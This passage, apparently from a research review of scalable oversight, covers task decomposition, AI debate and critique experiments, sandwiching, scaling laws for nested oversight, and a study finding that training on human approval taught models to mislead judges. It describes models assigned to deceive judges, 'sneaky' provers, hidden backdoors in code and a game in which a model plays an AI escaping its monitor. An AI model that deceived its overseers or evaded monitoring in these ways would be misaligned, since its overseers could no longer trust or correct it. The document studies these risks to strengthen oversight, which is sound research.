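The labellers were trained workers who lacked the time to read every book, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who lack expertise. Newer models can process a whole novel at once and no longer need the work divided, though the people checking their output still might.

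### Turning a vague wish into small choices

Decomposition can also help people say what they want before the AI starts work. Zhou and colleagues built their tool for someone who wants a website but can't write the detailed specification, or product requirements document, that a developer would use. The person begins with a sentence such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The tool then works as follows:

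1. An AI model draws up a tree of topics under five headings, which are the product overview, its core functions, technical requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and the user's experience.
2. For each topic at the end of a branch, the tool asks the person to pick from a few options or rank them. The person can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
3. The tool summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. Someone who wants a simple site, for example, might get fewer questions about advanced features.
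4. When no topics are left, a model writes the specification from all the answers.

The researchers tested the tool on 37 cases based on real websites. For each site, an AI model wrote a target specification to represent what the user really wanted, and AI also turned this into a checklist. The score was the share of checklist items that the finished specification met. The researchers compared the tool with an ordinary chat about the requirements and with a coding tool that asked no questions.

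| Model writing the specification | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary chat | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 54% is the rise from 35.9% to 55.4% with Gemini, or about 20 percentage points. Gemini did better with no questions than with the chat, and the tree's lead over using no questions was only nine points. With Claude, the tree's lead over the better alternative was about two points. The size of the GPT-5 gain is uncertain because the tree's overall lead of 16.7 points over the chat is hard to reconcile with its leads in the five separate parts of the specification, which are never more than 12.8 points.

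In these 37 cases, the AI model DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert and answered the tool's questions with access to the target specification. A real client has no such document and may not recognise a requirement when it appears among the options. To check the simulation, the researchers had people answer some of the same questions. The people agreed with each other 72% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them 68% of the time.

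Another AI model, Qwen3-235B, did the grading. GPT-5, Claude and Qwen agreed with each other on 87% to 90% of a sample of gradings, and human reviewers found only 0.5% of the checklist items unreasonable. These checks make the grades more credible, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 also built websites from the specifications and graded them itself. The sites based on the tree met 66% of the requirements, compared with 34% for those based on specifications written without questions. People who scored the sites that ran also preferred those based on the tree.

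Only one human non-expert used the tool, on ten cases. The score rose as this person answered more questions, as it had with the simulated user. But small choices are easy to leave to the AI. In one published exchange, about a service that monitors how fast websites load, the person took the recommended option on two of three questions. The finished specification also lacked two features in the target, a command-line tool and a way for other programs to connect to the service.

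Zhou and colleagues describe the results as "expert-level", but no specialist wrote a specification for comparison. The experiment shows that structured questions can get more information from a simulated user than a chat can, but not whether non-experts can match experts.

Limiting the person to simple choices accounted for only part of the gain. In a test on the first two parts of the specification, simple choices alone raised the score for core functions by 4.7%. A version that also carried earlier answers forward through the tree raised it by 11.7%. The researchers warn that carrying answers forward can also amplify an early misunderstanding.

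They then trained a smaller model to ask better questions, at first rewarding it only when the simulated user said "don't care" less often. This raised the score from 52.7% to 53.6%, and adding rewards from the AI grader raised it to 55.9%. The first reward could train the model to avoid subjects the user has never thought about, which may be where a non-expert most needs help.

### Checking an AI's answer step by step

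Experiments with larger numbers of real people have had mixed results. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people used AI advice to check claims that combined several facts. One claim was that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization is a party to it. Some participants judged such claims as a whole, while others checked the facts one at a time, using documents the AI had found.

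Checking one fact at a time did not improve accuracy overall. It helped when the AI's advice was misleading, particularly if participants paid attention to the individual steps, but it could also make people reject good advice. The researchers then asked some participants to consider how useful each document was. This made the results worse, probably because it added too much mental effort.

People may also like working in steps without doing any better. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot with two tools that split the analysis into parts the user could edit. The 18 participants felt more in control with the two tools and found it easier to check and correct the AI. They weren't more successful or faster, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate improvement.

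Steps seem more likely to help if they leave the person something to check and make it easier to check. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found that people checked an AI's reasoning faster and more accurately in interactive formats than in ordinary text. But in the large study of AI safety questions described earlier, people caught fewer errors when an AI gave them subtasks, often with the answers already filled in, than when they worked alone.

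### Which tasks survive splitting

A task splits well if people can judge each part on its own and there is a clear rule for combining the results. The claim about the trade treaty is true only if all three of its parts are true, and each part has its own evidence. The tree of website choices works partly because a client can choose who may post recipes without thinking about the site's colours. In the OpenAI experiment, four of the five books whose summaries scored highest were non-fiction, although only six of the 40 test books were.

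Fiction often loses its meaning when split into parts. A detail in the second chapter of a mystery may matter only once the reader knows who did it, and the hints that two characters are falling in love may each be too small for any chapter summary to include. Given only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model described a man's request for the heroine's hand as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking her to dance.

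Work that matters for oversight can have the same problem. The school budget described earlier does, and the questions about deception in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* may too.

One remedy is to let people look at the original whenever a step confuses them. Wu and colleagues thought this might have kept errors from building up as much, but it would have made the labellers' task harder. Another is to divide the work by difficulty. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (2026) proposes giving each step to the cheapest person or model that can do it adequately and saving experts for the most demanding ones. If the hardest parts are choosing the steps and combining the answers, experts would do those and non-experts the rest, so the work would still need experts but take less of their time.

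### A test of decomposition

A good test would use a task where some errors are confined to one place and others are spread across several. AI-written cost estimates for building projects would work, with quantity surveyors (specialists in building costs) as the experts. Half of the estimates would be sound. A quarter would contain a local error, such as the wrong price for a door, and a quarter would contain an error that can only be found by comparing sections, such as three sections that all assume scaffolding when none of them includes its cost.

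Researchers would randomly assign non-experts, all with the same AI model, to one of four ways of checking an estimate:

- Five people each spend ten minutes on different steps chosen by the AI.
- Five people each spend ten minutes on different steps chosen by a surveyor.
- Five people each spend ten minutes on the whole estimate and then vote.
- One person spends 50 minutes on the whole estimate.

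Every estimate would therefore get the same 50 minutes of non-expert time. The voting group matters because five people may do better than one even if nobody splits the task. Surveyors would check the same estimates without AI, and the researchers would also record the AI's own verdicts.

To detect a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of spread-out errors caught, each group would need about 170 independent verdicts. If each team checks ten estimates with such errors and its verdicts are moderately correlated (ρ = 0.1), each group would need about 33 teams, or 165 people if the teams have five members.

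If the teams using the AI's steps caught more local errors than the voting teams but fewer spread-out ones, decomposition would be useful only when someone else checks the whole estimate. If only the surveyor's steps worked, non-experts would still need an expert to divide the task. The best result for decomposition would be for teams using the AI's steps to match the surveyors on both types of error without rejecting more sound estimates.

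## Do debates and AI critics help?

In a debate or critique, another AI searches for mistakes, and the person only has to judge the ones it reports. In several experiments, human judges were more accurate with debates than with a single adviser that is wrong half the time, typically by about 10 percentage points. An adviser that chooses its own answer is much harder to beat. AI critics help people find flaws, but they also report flaws that don't exist.

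### The usual experiment

Many debate experiments use QuALITY, the set of reading questions from the 2022 sandwiching experiment. The judge gets a question about a short story and two possible answers, one right and one wrong, but can't read the story. Two debaters who have read it each defend one answer and may show the judge short quotations. Software confirms that each quotation comes from the story, so the judge can trust that it is genuine even if the argument around it is false.

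The judge is a non-expert only because they don't have the story. Anyone could become an expert on one of these questions by reading for half an hour.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) sets up consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. The adviser has read the story but must defend a randomly assigned answer, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time and does its best to hide this.

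### An adviser who is wrong half the time

A judge's accuracy with one adviser depends heavily on how often the adviser is right:

judge's accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the share of questions on which the adviser is right, r is the judge's accuracy on those questions, and c is the error-catch rate. Suppose r is 90% and c is 40%. If the adviser is right half the time, the judge scores 65%. If the same adviser can choose its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the judge scores 85%. A judge who scores 80% with a debate would therefore do 15 points better than in the first case and five points worse than in the second, even though the error-catch rate is the same in both.

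In open consultancy, the adviser chooses its own answer. Fabien Roger proposed it in 2024 and wanted developers to train the adviser to be convincing, which would make open consultancy harder to beat. *Confirmation bias* reports that even the version without this training is hard to beat reliably.

Open consultancy is closer to what people would do without a debate, which is to ask the AI and decide whether to believe it. But its average can be good even when people catch few of the AI's errors, as the random adviser shows. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other methods. They propose measuring how much better an AI scores under each method when it tells the truth than when it deceives.

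A debate also lets the judge hear both sides, which a single adviser doesn't. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates this benefit from the effect of debating by also testing double consultancy, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. On hard questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. More than half of the debate's nine-point lead over the single adviser therefore came from hearing both sides. On easy questions, debate led double consultancy by only 0.3 points.

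### Quotations helped before arguments did

The earliest of these experiments with human judges, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit from arguments. Paid writers argued for the right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions and picked up to three quotations to support each. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to skim the story and choose an answer. They did better when they also saw the quotations, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement. In a survey afterwards, workers who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

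The writers had not responded to each other, so the judges had not seen a debate. The same team therefore added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). This time 16 judges, the better-performing half of a trial group, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

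Rewarding judges for caution helped more than giving them arguments. When the researchers made it worthwhile for judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, wrong answers fell from 17.5% to 13.7% without arguments and from 20.7% to 13.3% with them. Right answers also fell, because the judges abstained about a fifth of the time. The arguments may have added little because the judges could look at the story themselves.

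### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judges. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate, but lost a small part of their score for each extra round.

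Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The judges began close to 50–50 on almost every question, while people who read the stories without a time limit had all answered these questions correctly. Debate therefore closed about 68% of the gap between 50% and 100% accuracy, and consultancy closed 48%.

The mistakes suggest that debate's advantage over consultancy would grow with more skilled debaters and advisers. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the adviser had obscured the evidence. With more skill, honest debaters should miss less, while dishonest advisers should get better at hiding evidence. However, debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Michael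 and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not yet have been good enough at arguing or deceiving.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did get a benefit from AI debaters. They used the newer GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument so that a second model could pick the most persuasive. After three rounds, the percentages of correct verdicts were:

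| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |
| With the whole story | 89 (from earlier work) | 92.5 |

The human judges seem to have matched the experts, but the experts' 89% score comes from earlier readers who answered a broader set of questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. Debate closed 97% of the gap between non-experts and experts if the expert score is taken as 89%, but 70% if experts would have scored 100% on the questions that were kept.

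More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. Debaters were also more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill, as proponents of debate predict. But questions about a short story are a favourable case, because a debater who has read it can usually find the passage that exposes a false claim. They don't test how well debate handles obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can find the flaw.

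### Judges who can see the whole problem

Future AI systems may both know more and reason better than their supervisors. Debate therefore also has to work when the judge can see everything relevant but still can't figure out the answer.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate, consultancy and direct answers on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. Summarising the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) write that debate offered little benefit over answering directly when the debaters had no hidden information. It could lower accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one. AI judges may also lack practice at judging debates, since developers mostly train them to answer questions.

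Researchers at New York University tried a similar test with people. Five judges who couldn't program had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. They heard either two AI debaters or one adviser assigned at random, and they could use a search engine. Success would have been much stronger evidence for debate than the story experiments, because a few quotations can't teach a judge to program.

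The researchers stopped after two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. On easy questions, the AI models argued so badly for wrong answers that they seldom fooled anyone. On harder ones, they made obvious mistakes whichever side they defended. Claude 3 Opus also refused to help when its instructions hinted at misleading the judge. The judges did well even with a single adviser, so there was little deception for debate to counter. The researchers considered the set-up invalid and did not treat the result as evidence against debate.

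One reader was puzzled that the judges used the search engine so little, and suggested asking both debaters what to search for, because even a persuasive AI can't change what other sources say.

### Contested and unfamiliar facts

More recent studies with human judges have used questions about the real world, on which people often already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, and cited research to support its arguments.

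Judges improved from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, while their accuracy slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also report how judges did when the adviser was right and when it was wrong, so the two can be separated:

| | Right before | Right after | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% | 448 |
| Consultancy, adviser right | 62% | 84% | 218 |
| Consultancy, adviser wrong | 61% | 37% | 230 |

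By the formula above, these judges would have been more accurate with an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time than they were with the debates, if they trusted it to the same degree. But they would still have caught only 37% of its errors. In the debates, one side always argued for the wrong answer, and judges chose the right one 70% of the time. Debate may therefore be a useful safeguard even where an ordinary adviser gives higher average accuracy.

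Debate's benefit over consultancy was much clearer for people with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, which could be chance). Advisers who argued for the wrong answer especially harmed the mainstream group's accuracy, which fell from 64% to 29% in those sessions.

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Roughly half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The debaters had no hidden text to quote.

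Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished less than eight points above guessing. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after a debate and 39 of 80 after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

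Combining several judges worked better. A vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time after debates, up from 45.8% before. Letting judges discuss the question among themselves added nothing. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. This gives some support to training reward models only on confident choices, an idea that looked doubtful when people had a single, misleading adviser.

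AI judges had mixed results on the same debates. When the researchers planted no belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they could learn little from a debate and it might confuse them.

### Critics that find flaws and invent them

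A critique is simpler than a debate. One AI lists possible flaws in an output, and a person decides which are real. OpenAI researchers tested this on summaries in 2022 (William Saunders and colleagues) and on code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT (Nat McAleese and colleagues). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the critiques in both studies helped people find flaws, but that critics can also invent problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so critics may need to improve just to keep finding the flaws in stronger models' answers.

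False warnings can cancel much of a critic's benefit. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug. A critic finds 16 of the bugs but also reports a bug in 16 of the 80 sound programs, so half of its warnings are false. A person who believes every warning catches 80% of the bugs but rejects 16 sound programs. A programmer who checks the warnings and dismisses 12 of the false ones and two of the real ones catches 70% of the bugs and rejects only four sound programs. Someone who can't program can't check the warnings this way, and the critic doesn't help either person find the four bugs it missed.

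Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps, using AI models as judges. The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The judge could see the problem and had to decide whether a stronger model's answer was right. For comparison, they used open consultancy, in which the stronger model defended an answer it had chosen. In the debates, a second copy of that model explained why it agreed or disagreed with the answer, and then both could respond.

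Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference in the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the three pairs that improved, the share of bad answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many good answers as before.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic had written. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% under debate, where it had begun to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it, much as people defer to an AI. Each of the five pairs met both conditions or neither, and five pairs are too few to show which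 condition matters more.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving out the rebuttals would make the method cheaper to run, but they might still help in training by discouraging debaters from making false claims.

In the successful pairs, the judge's score also ended within three points of the critic's, so the judge had learned to be about as good as the critic but no better. Experiments with people should therefore also record the critic's own verdicts.

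### A test set of expert-marked errors

A judge can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. If a critic invents a flaw in a program that contains a different bug, a judge who believes the critic still reaches the right verdict, and most experiments would count this as a success. But the same critic could also get a correct program rejected.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a resource for detecting this. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and a mix of other subjects, including law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Together they contain about 2,400 items that experts marked as reliable. For most flawed solutions, the experts also recorded where the error is or what is wrong, so researchers can compare a critic's complaint with the real mistake.

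The AI models they tested often recognised a flawed solution without identifying the flaw. GPT-4o, for example, was close to the best models at telling sound science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at saying where the first error was. The results for the best model and for human experts varied by task:

| Task | Best model named the error | Experts named the error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 80% | 34% |
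| Lojban translations, sentence by sentence | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |

The medical comparison tested a single clinician against errors that several clinicians had agreed on, so a panel might have scored higher than 34%. Another AI model judged whether each description matched the experts' own, and it may have favoured some ways of describing an error. Even so, the low human scores on two tasks show that one unassisted expert can be a weak standard for finding mistakes. A non-expert with a good critic might match such an expert and still miss many errors.

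The last row matters most for debate. It shows that both people and AI models are bad at finding the fault in an argument that reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reasons.

### Missing information or missing skill

A common explanation for the mixed record is that debate helps most when the judge lacks information that a debater can quote and the judge can trust. When the judge lacks skill, more words may not help. The studies fit this fairly well, with two exceptions:

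| Study | What the judge lacked | Effect of arguments or debate |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both studies | Time to read the story | None |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | 84%, against 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | The story | None |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | The story | 88%, against 78% with consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | Knowledge of the research | 70%, against 60% with consultancy |
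| Carro and colleagues, human judges | Knowledge of the topic | 58%, against 49% with consultancy |
| Elasky and colleagues, AI judges | Skill | Better in three of five pairs |

The first exception is GPT-4, whose debates didn't help judges who couldn't read the stories. These judges lacked the same information as those in the human debates, and GPT-4 could quote from the stories. But even trustworthy quotations help only if the honest debater picks the right ones, so the debaters' skill matters as well as what the judge doesn't know.

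The other exception is the success with code and puzzles, where the judge could see the whole problem. One pair succeeded even though the judge was much less skilled than the debater, solving only 12.5% of the puzzles alone compared with the debater's 62.5%. A critic can sometimes turn a hard problem into an easy check, as in Leike's example of an input that makes a program fail.

A better explanation is therefore that debate helps when it gives the judge something they can check. A verified quotation is the simplest case, since anyone who can read can compare it with a claim. An input that makes a program fail is harder to use, but checking it is still much easier than finding the bug. Debate should help least when judging the disputed point takes the same expertise as the original question, as it might if two doctors disagreed about whether a shadow on a scan looked suspicious.

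For people, however, this is still mostly a guess. The judges in the successful human studies lacked a text or some facts rather than skill. The New York University project was the only one here that tried to test human judges who really lacked skill, and it ended before it could test anything. The AI judges that checked a critic's counterexample could already read code, which many non-experts can't.

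### A test of debate and critique

Researchers could test both kinds of shortage at once using company accounts. An AI would prepare many sets of accounts for small businesses and say whether each set is correct. People with no accounting training would then judge its work. Each judge would see 20 sets, ten of them correct. Five would contradict a contract or invoice that the judge hasn't seen, and a single quotation from that document would be enough to show the error. The other five would show the judge every relevant figure but break an accounting rule, for example by counting three years of prepaid fees as this year's income.

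Researchers would randomly assign the judges to one of four groups:

- One group sees the accounts without the AI's verdict.
- Another sees the AI's verdict and its defence of it, as in open consultancy.
- A third also gets one critique from a second AI, which is free to agree.
- The last group gets the same critique followed by two rounds of replies.

Both AIs could quote any document, and software would verify the quotations. Accountants with all the documents would judge the same accounts without AI. The researchers would also record the critic's own verdicts and ask every judge who rejects a set of accounts to say what is wrong. A rejection for an invented reason would not count as catching the error.

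The main question is whether a critique helps more with errors involving missing documents than with errors involving accounting rules. To detect a difference of 15 percentage points between the two improvements, each group would need about 340 independent verdicts on each type of error. If each person judges five errors of each type, and each person's answers are moderately correlated (ρ = 0.1), each group would need about 95 people.

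If critiques and debates helped people only with the missing documents, they would be useful for finding evidence but would give little reason to expect that people could supervise an AI more skilled than themselves. If they also helped people catch broken accounting rules about as often as accountants do, without making them reject sound accounts more often, the case for debate would be much stronger than it is now. If the judges' verdicts were no better than the critic's own, the judges would be adding nothing, and oversight would depend on trusting the critic.

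## Do today's results carry over to systems better than every expert?

Nobody knows, because almost every experiment so far relied on someone who could tell the AI's good work from its bad work. In Cotra's sandwiching design, experts who outperform the model do this. On many tasks such experts no longer exist, so researchers use substitutes, each of which leaves out part of the problem. The most direct attempt at a forecast suggests that oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows. Training can help or hurt oversight, depending on what it rewards.

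### Losing the expert standard

GPQA, a test from 2023, shows how fast the experts lost their lead. It has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that searching the web wouldn't be enough to answer them. Guessing scores 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the original human scores. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could use the whole web and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. People who had a doctorate in the right field, or were working towards one, scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for problems they identified afterwards.

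Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Both experts who checked each question answered it correctly, and most non-experts got it wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. By September 2026, the best score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking was 95.45%, or nine wrong answers, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the top.

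The 95% and the experts' 65% aren't directly comparable, because the subset contains only questions that two experts got right. But once a model is ahead of the experts, their own answers become a poor way to grade it in a sandwiching experiment. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, an expert answers 740 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If the expert grades the model by her own answers, she catches 37 of its 50 errors but also marks 247 of its right answers as wrong, so most of her objections are mistaken.

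GPQA doesn't have this problem because the specialists who wrote each question supplied the answer, which only works for questions somebody can already answer.

### Substitutes for the missing expert

In artificial sandwiching, a weaker AI model takes the place of the human non-expert. Experiments then take hours instead of weeks, and researchers can use any task that the weaker model can't do alone. Kenton and colleagues' study of debate used weaker models as judges.

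The weaker and stronger models differ in ability, but usually not in their goals. If the stronger model is just a better version of the same assistant, the weaker one should ask it to do the task, and the experiment shows nothing about oversight. Researchers therefore have to create a conflict, for example by telling one debater to defend a wrong answer. A weak model also makes different mistakes from a person. In Carro and colleagues' debates, people became more accurate, while the smallest AI judge ended up slightly below chance.

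Researchers can instead keep human judges and give them tasks with known answers, hiding the answers from them. This removes the need for an expert grader but limits the experiment to problems that people can already solve or check. Researchers can plant errors in harder material, but planted errors may not resemble real ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the 2024 study of training on human approval, gives an example. In earlier research, a detector that reads a model's internal activity was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. A similar detector was little better than guessing on flawed programs from ordinary RLHF.

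The easiest substitute is to deny capable people time or information, as most of the debate experiments did. These judges have real human biases, which a weak model doesn't have. But time and information are easy to give back, whereas someone who has never studied topology may still be unable to follow a proof in it after a week.

### How the odds change as the gap grows

If no experiment can include a system better than every expert, researchers can at least measure how oversight changes as the gap widens and extend the trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with AI models on both sides. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it, and gave each player an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. The chance that the overseer wins depends on d, the system's lead in rating points:

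chance of successful oversight = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The chance is 50% if the two are level, 24% if the system leads by 200 points, and 9% if it leads by 400.

Each model got one rating as an overseer and another as the system being overseen. The researchers compared both with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected that, as general ability increases, a model's rating in any one game would stay flat until the model is able enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once further ability no longer helps.

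They also studied what they call nested oversight, which is close to Leike's idea of a chain of helpers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. The chain fails if any step fails.

For example, suppose the overseer leads by 200 points in the game when it and the system have equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability raises either side's rating in the game by one point. Suppose also that the system is 600 points ahead in general ability.

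- With one step, the system leads by 600 − 200 = 400 points, so oversight succeeds 9% of the time.
- With two steps of 300 points, the stronger side leads by 100 each time. Each step succeeds 36% of the time, and both succeed 13% of the time.
- With three steps of 200 points, the two sides are level each time. Each step is a coin toss, and all three succeed 12.5% of the time.

Two steps are therefore best, but they don't help much. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

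| System's lead in general ability | One step | Best number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 50% (one step) |
| 400 | 24% | 25% (two steps) |
| 600 | 9% | 13% (two steps) |
| 800 | 3% | 7% (three steps) |

A chain helps far more when the overseer has a large built-in advantage. If the overseer led by 600 points at equal ability, overseeing a system 1,000 points ahead would succeed only 9% of the time in one step, but 62% in five.

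Engels and colleagues measured the real slopes in four games. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly working against them. In Debate, a judge has to pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects programs for a hidden flaw. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company and another plays the company's monitor. The last column assumes the best number of steps and a system 400 points ahead:

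| Game | System's rating as ability rises | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises faster | Rises slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so Debate's much higher score doesn't show that it is safer. More encouragingly, overseers gained more from extra ability than the systems did in every game except Backdoor Code. Even there, stronger models were better at producing hidden flaws that worked, but those flaws were no harder to detect.

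I would put little weight on the exact percentages.

The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so every estimate for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation. The players were AI models instructed to play a role, and in a real chain an error at one step might make the next step more likely to fail. The trend's direction is therefore more credible than its size. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a failure, as Engels and colleagues point out. Even if oversight succeeded 99% of the time, it would more likely than not fail at least once in 69 attempts.

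### Training on people's approval

Those games used finished models, but training on human judgements can change how easy a system's errors are to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested this by having people judge a model's work from before and after such training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to check each answer about a long story, with the story in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program and could run it.

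Approval rose while correctness barely changed, and the error-catch rates, worked out from the published rates of wrongly approved outputs, fell in all three set-ups:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Errors caught before training | Errors caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
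| Programs, the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

Less effort doesn't explain the drop, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs from after the training.

A later re-examination casts doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories, so they couldn't favour correct answers over plausible ones. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly.

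They repeated the training with the general reward model, using complete stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the tests on people. They accept that the danger itself is plausible.

The original researchers told those who reran the experiment that they had limited the judges' information on purpose, because real judges often lack the full picture. People overseeing a system better than every expert would lack it too. But such a system would often have the right answer, while the model in the experiment usually had no way to find it. The 2024 figures are therefore best read as describing a case in which neither the model nor the judges could find the truth. The rerun suggests that training on approval can make a model more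 accurate when the reward is given with access to the facts.

### Training for answers that are easy to check

Developers can also reward a model for making its work checkable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
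2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

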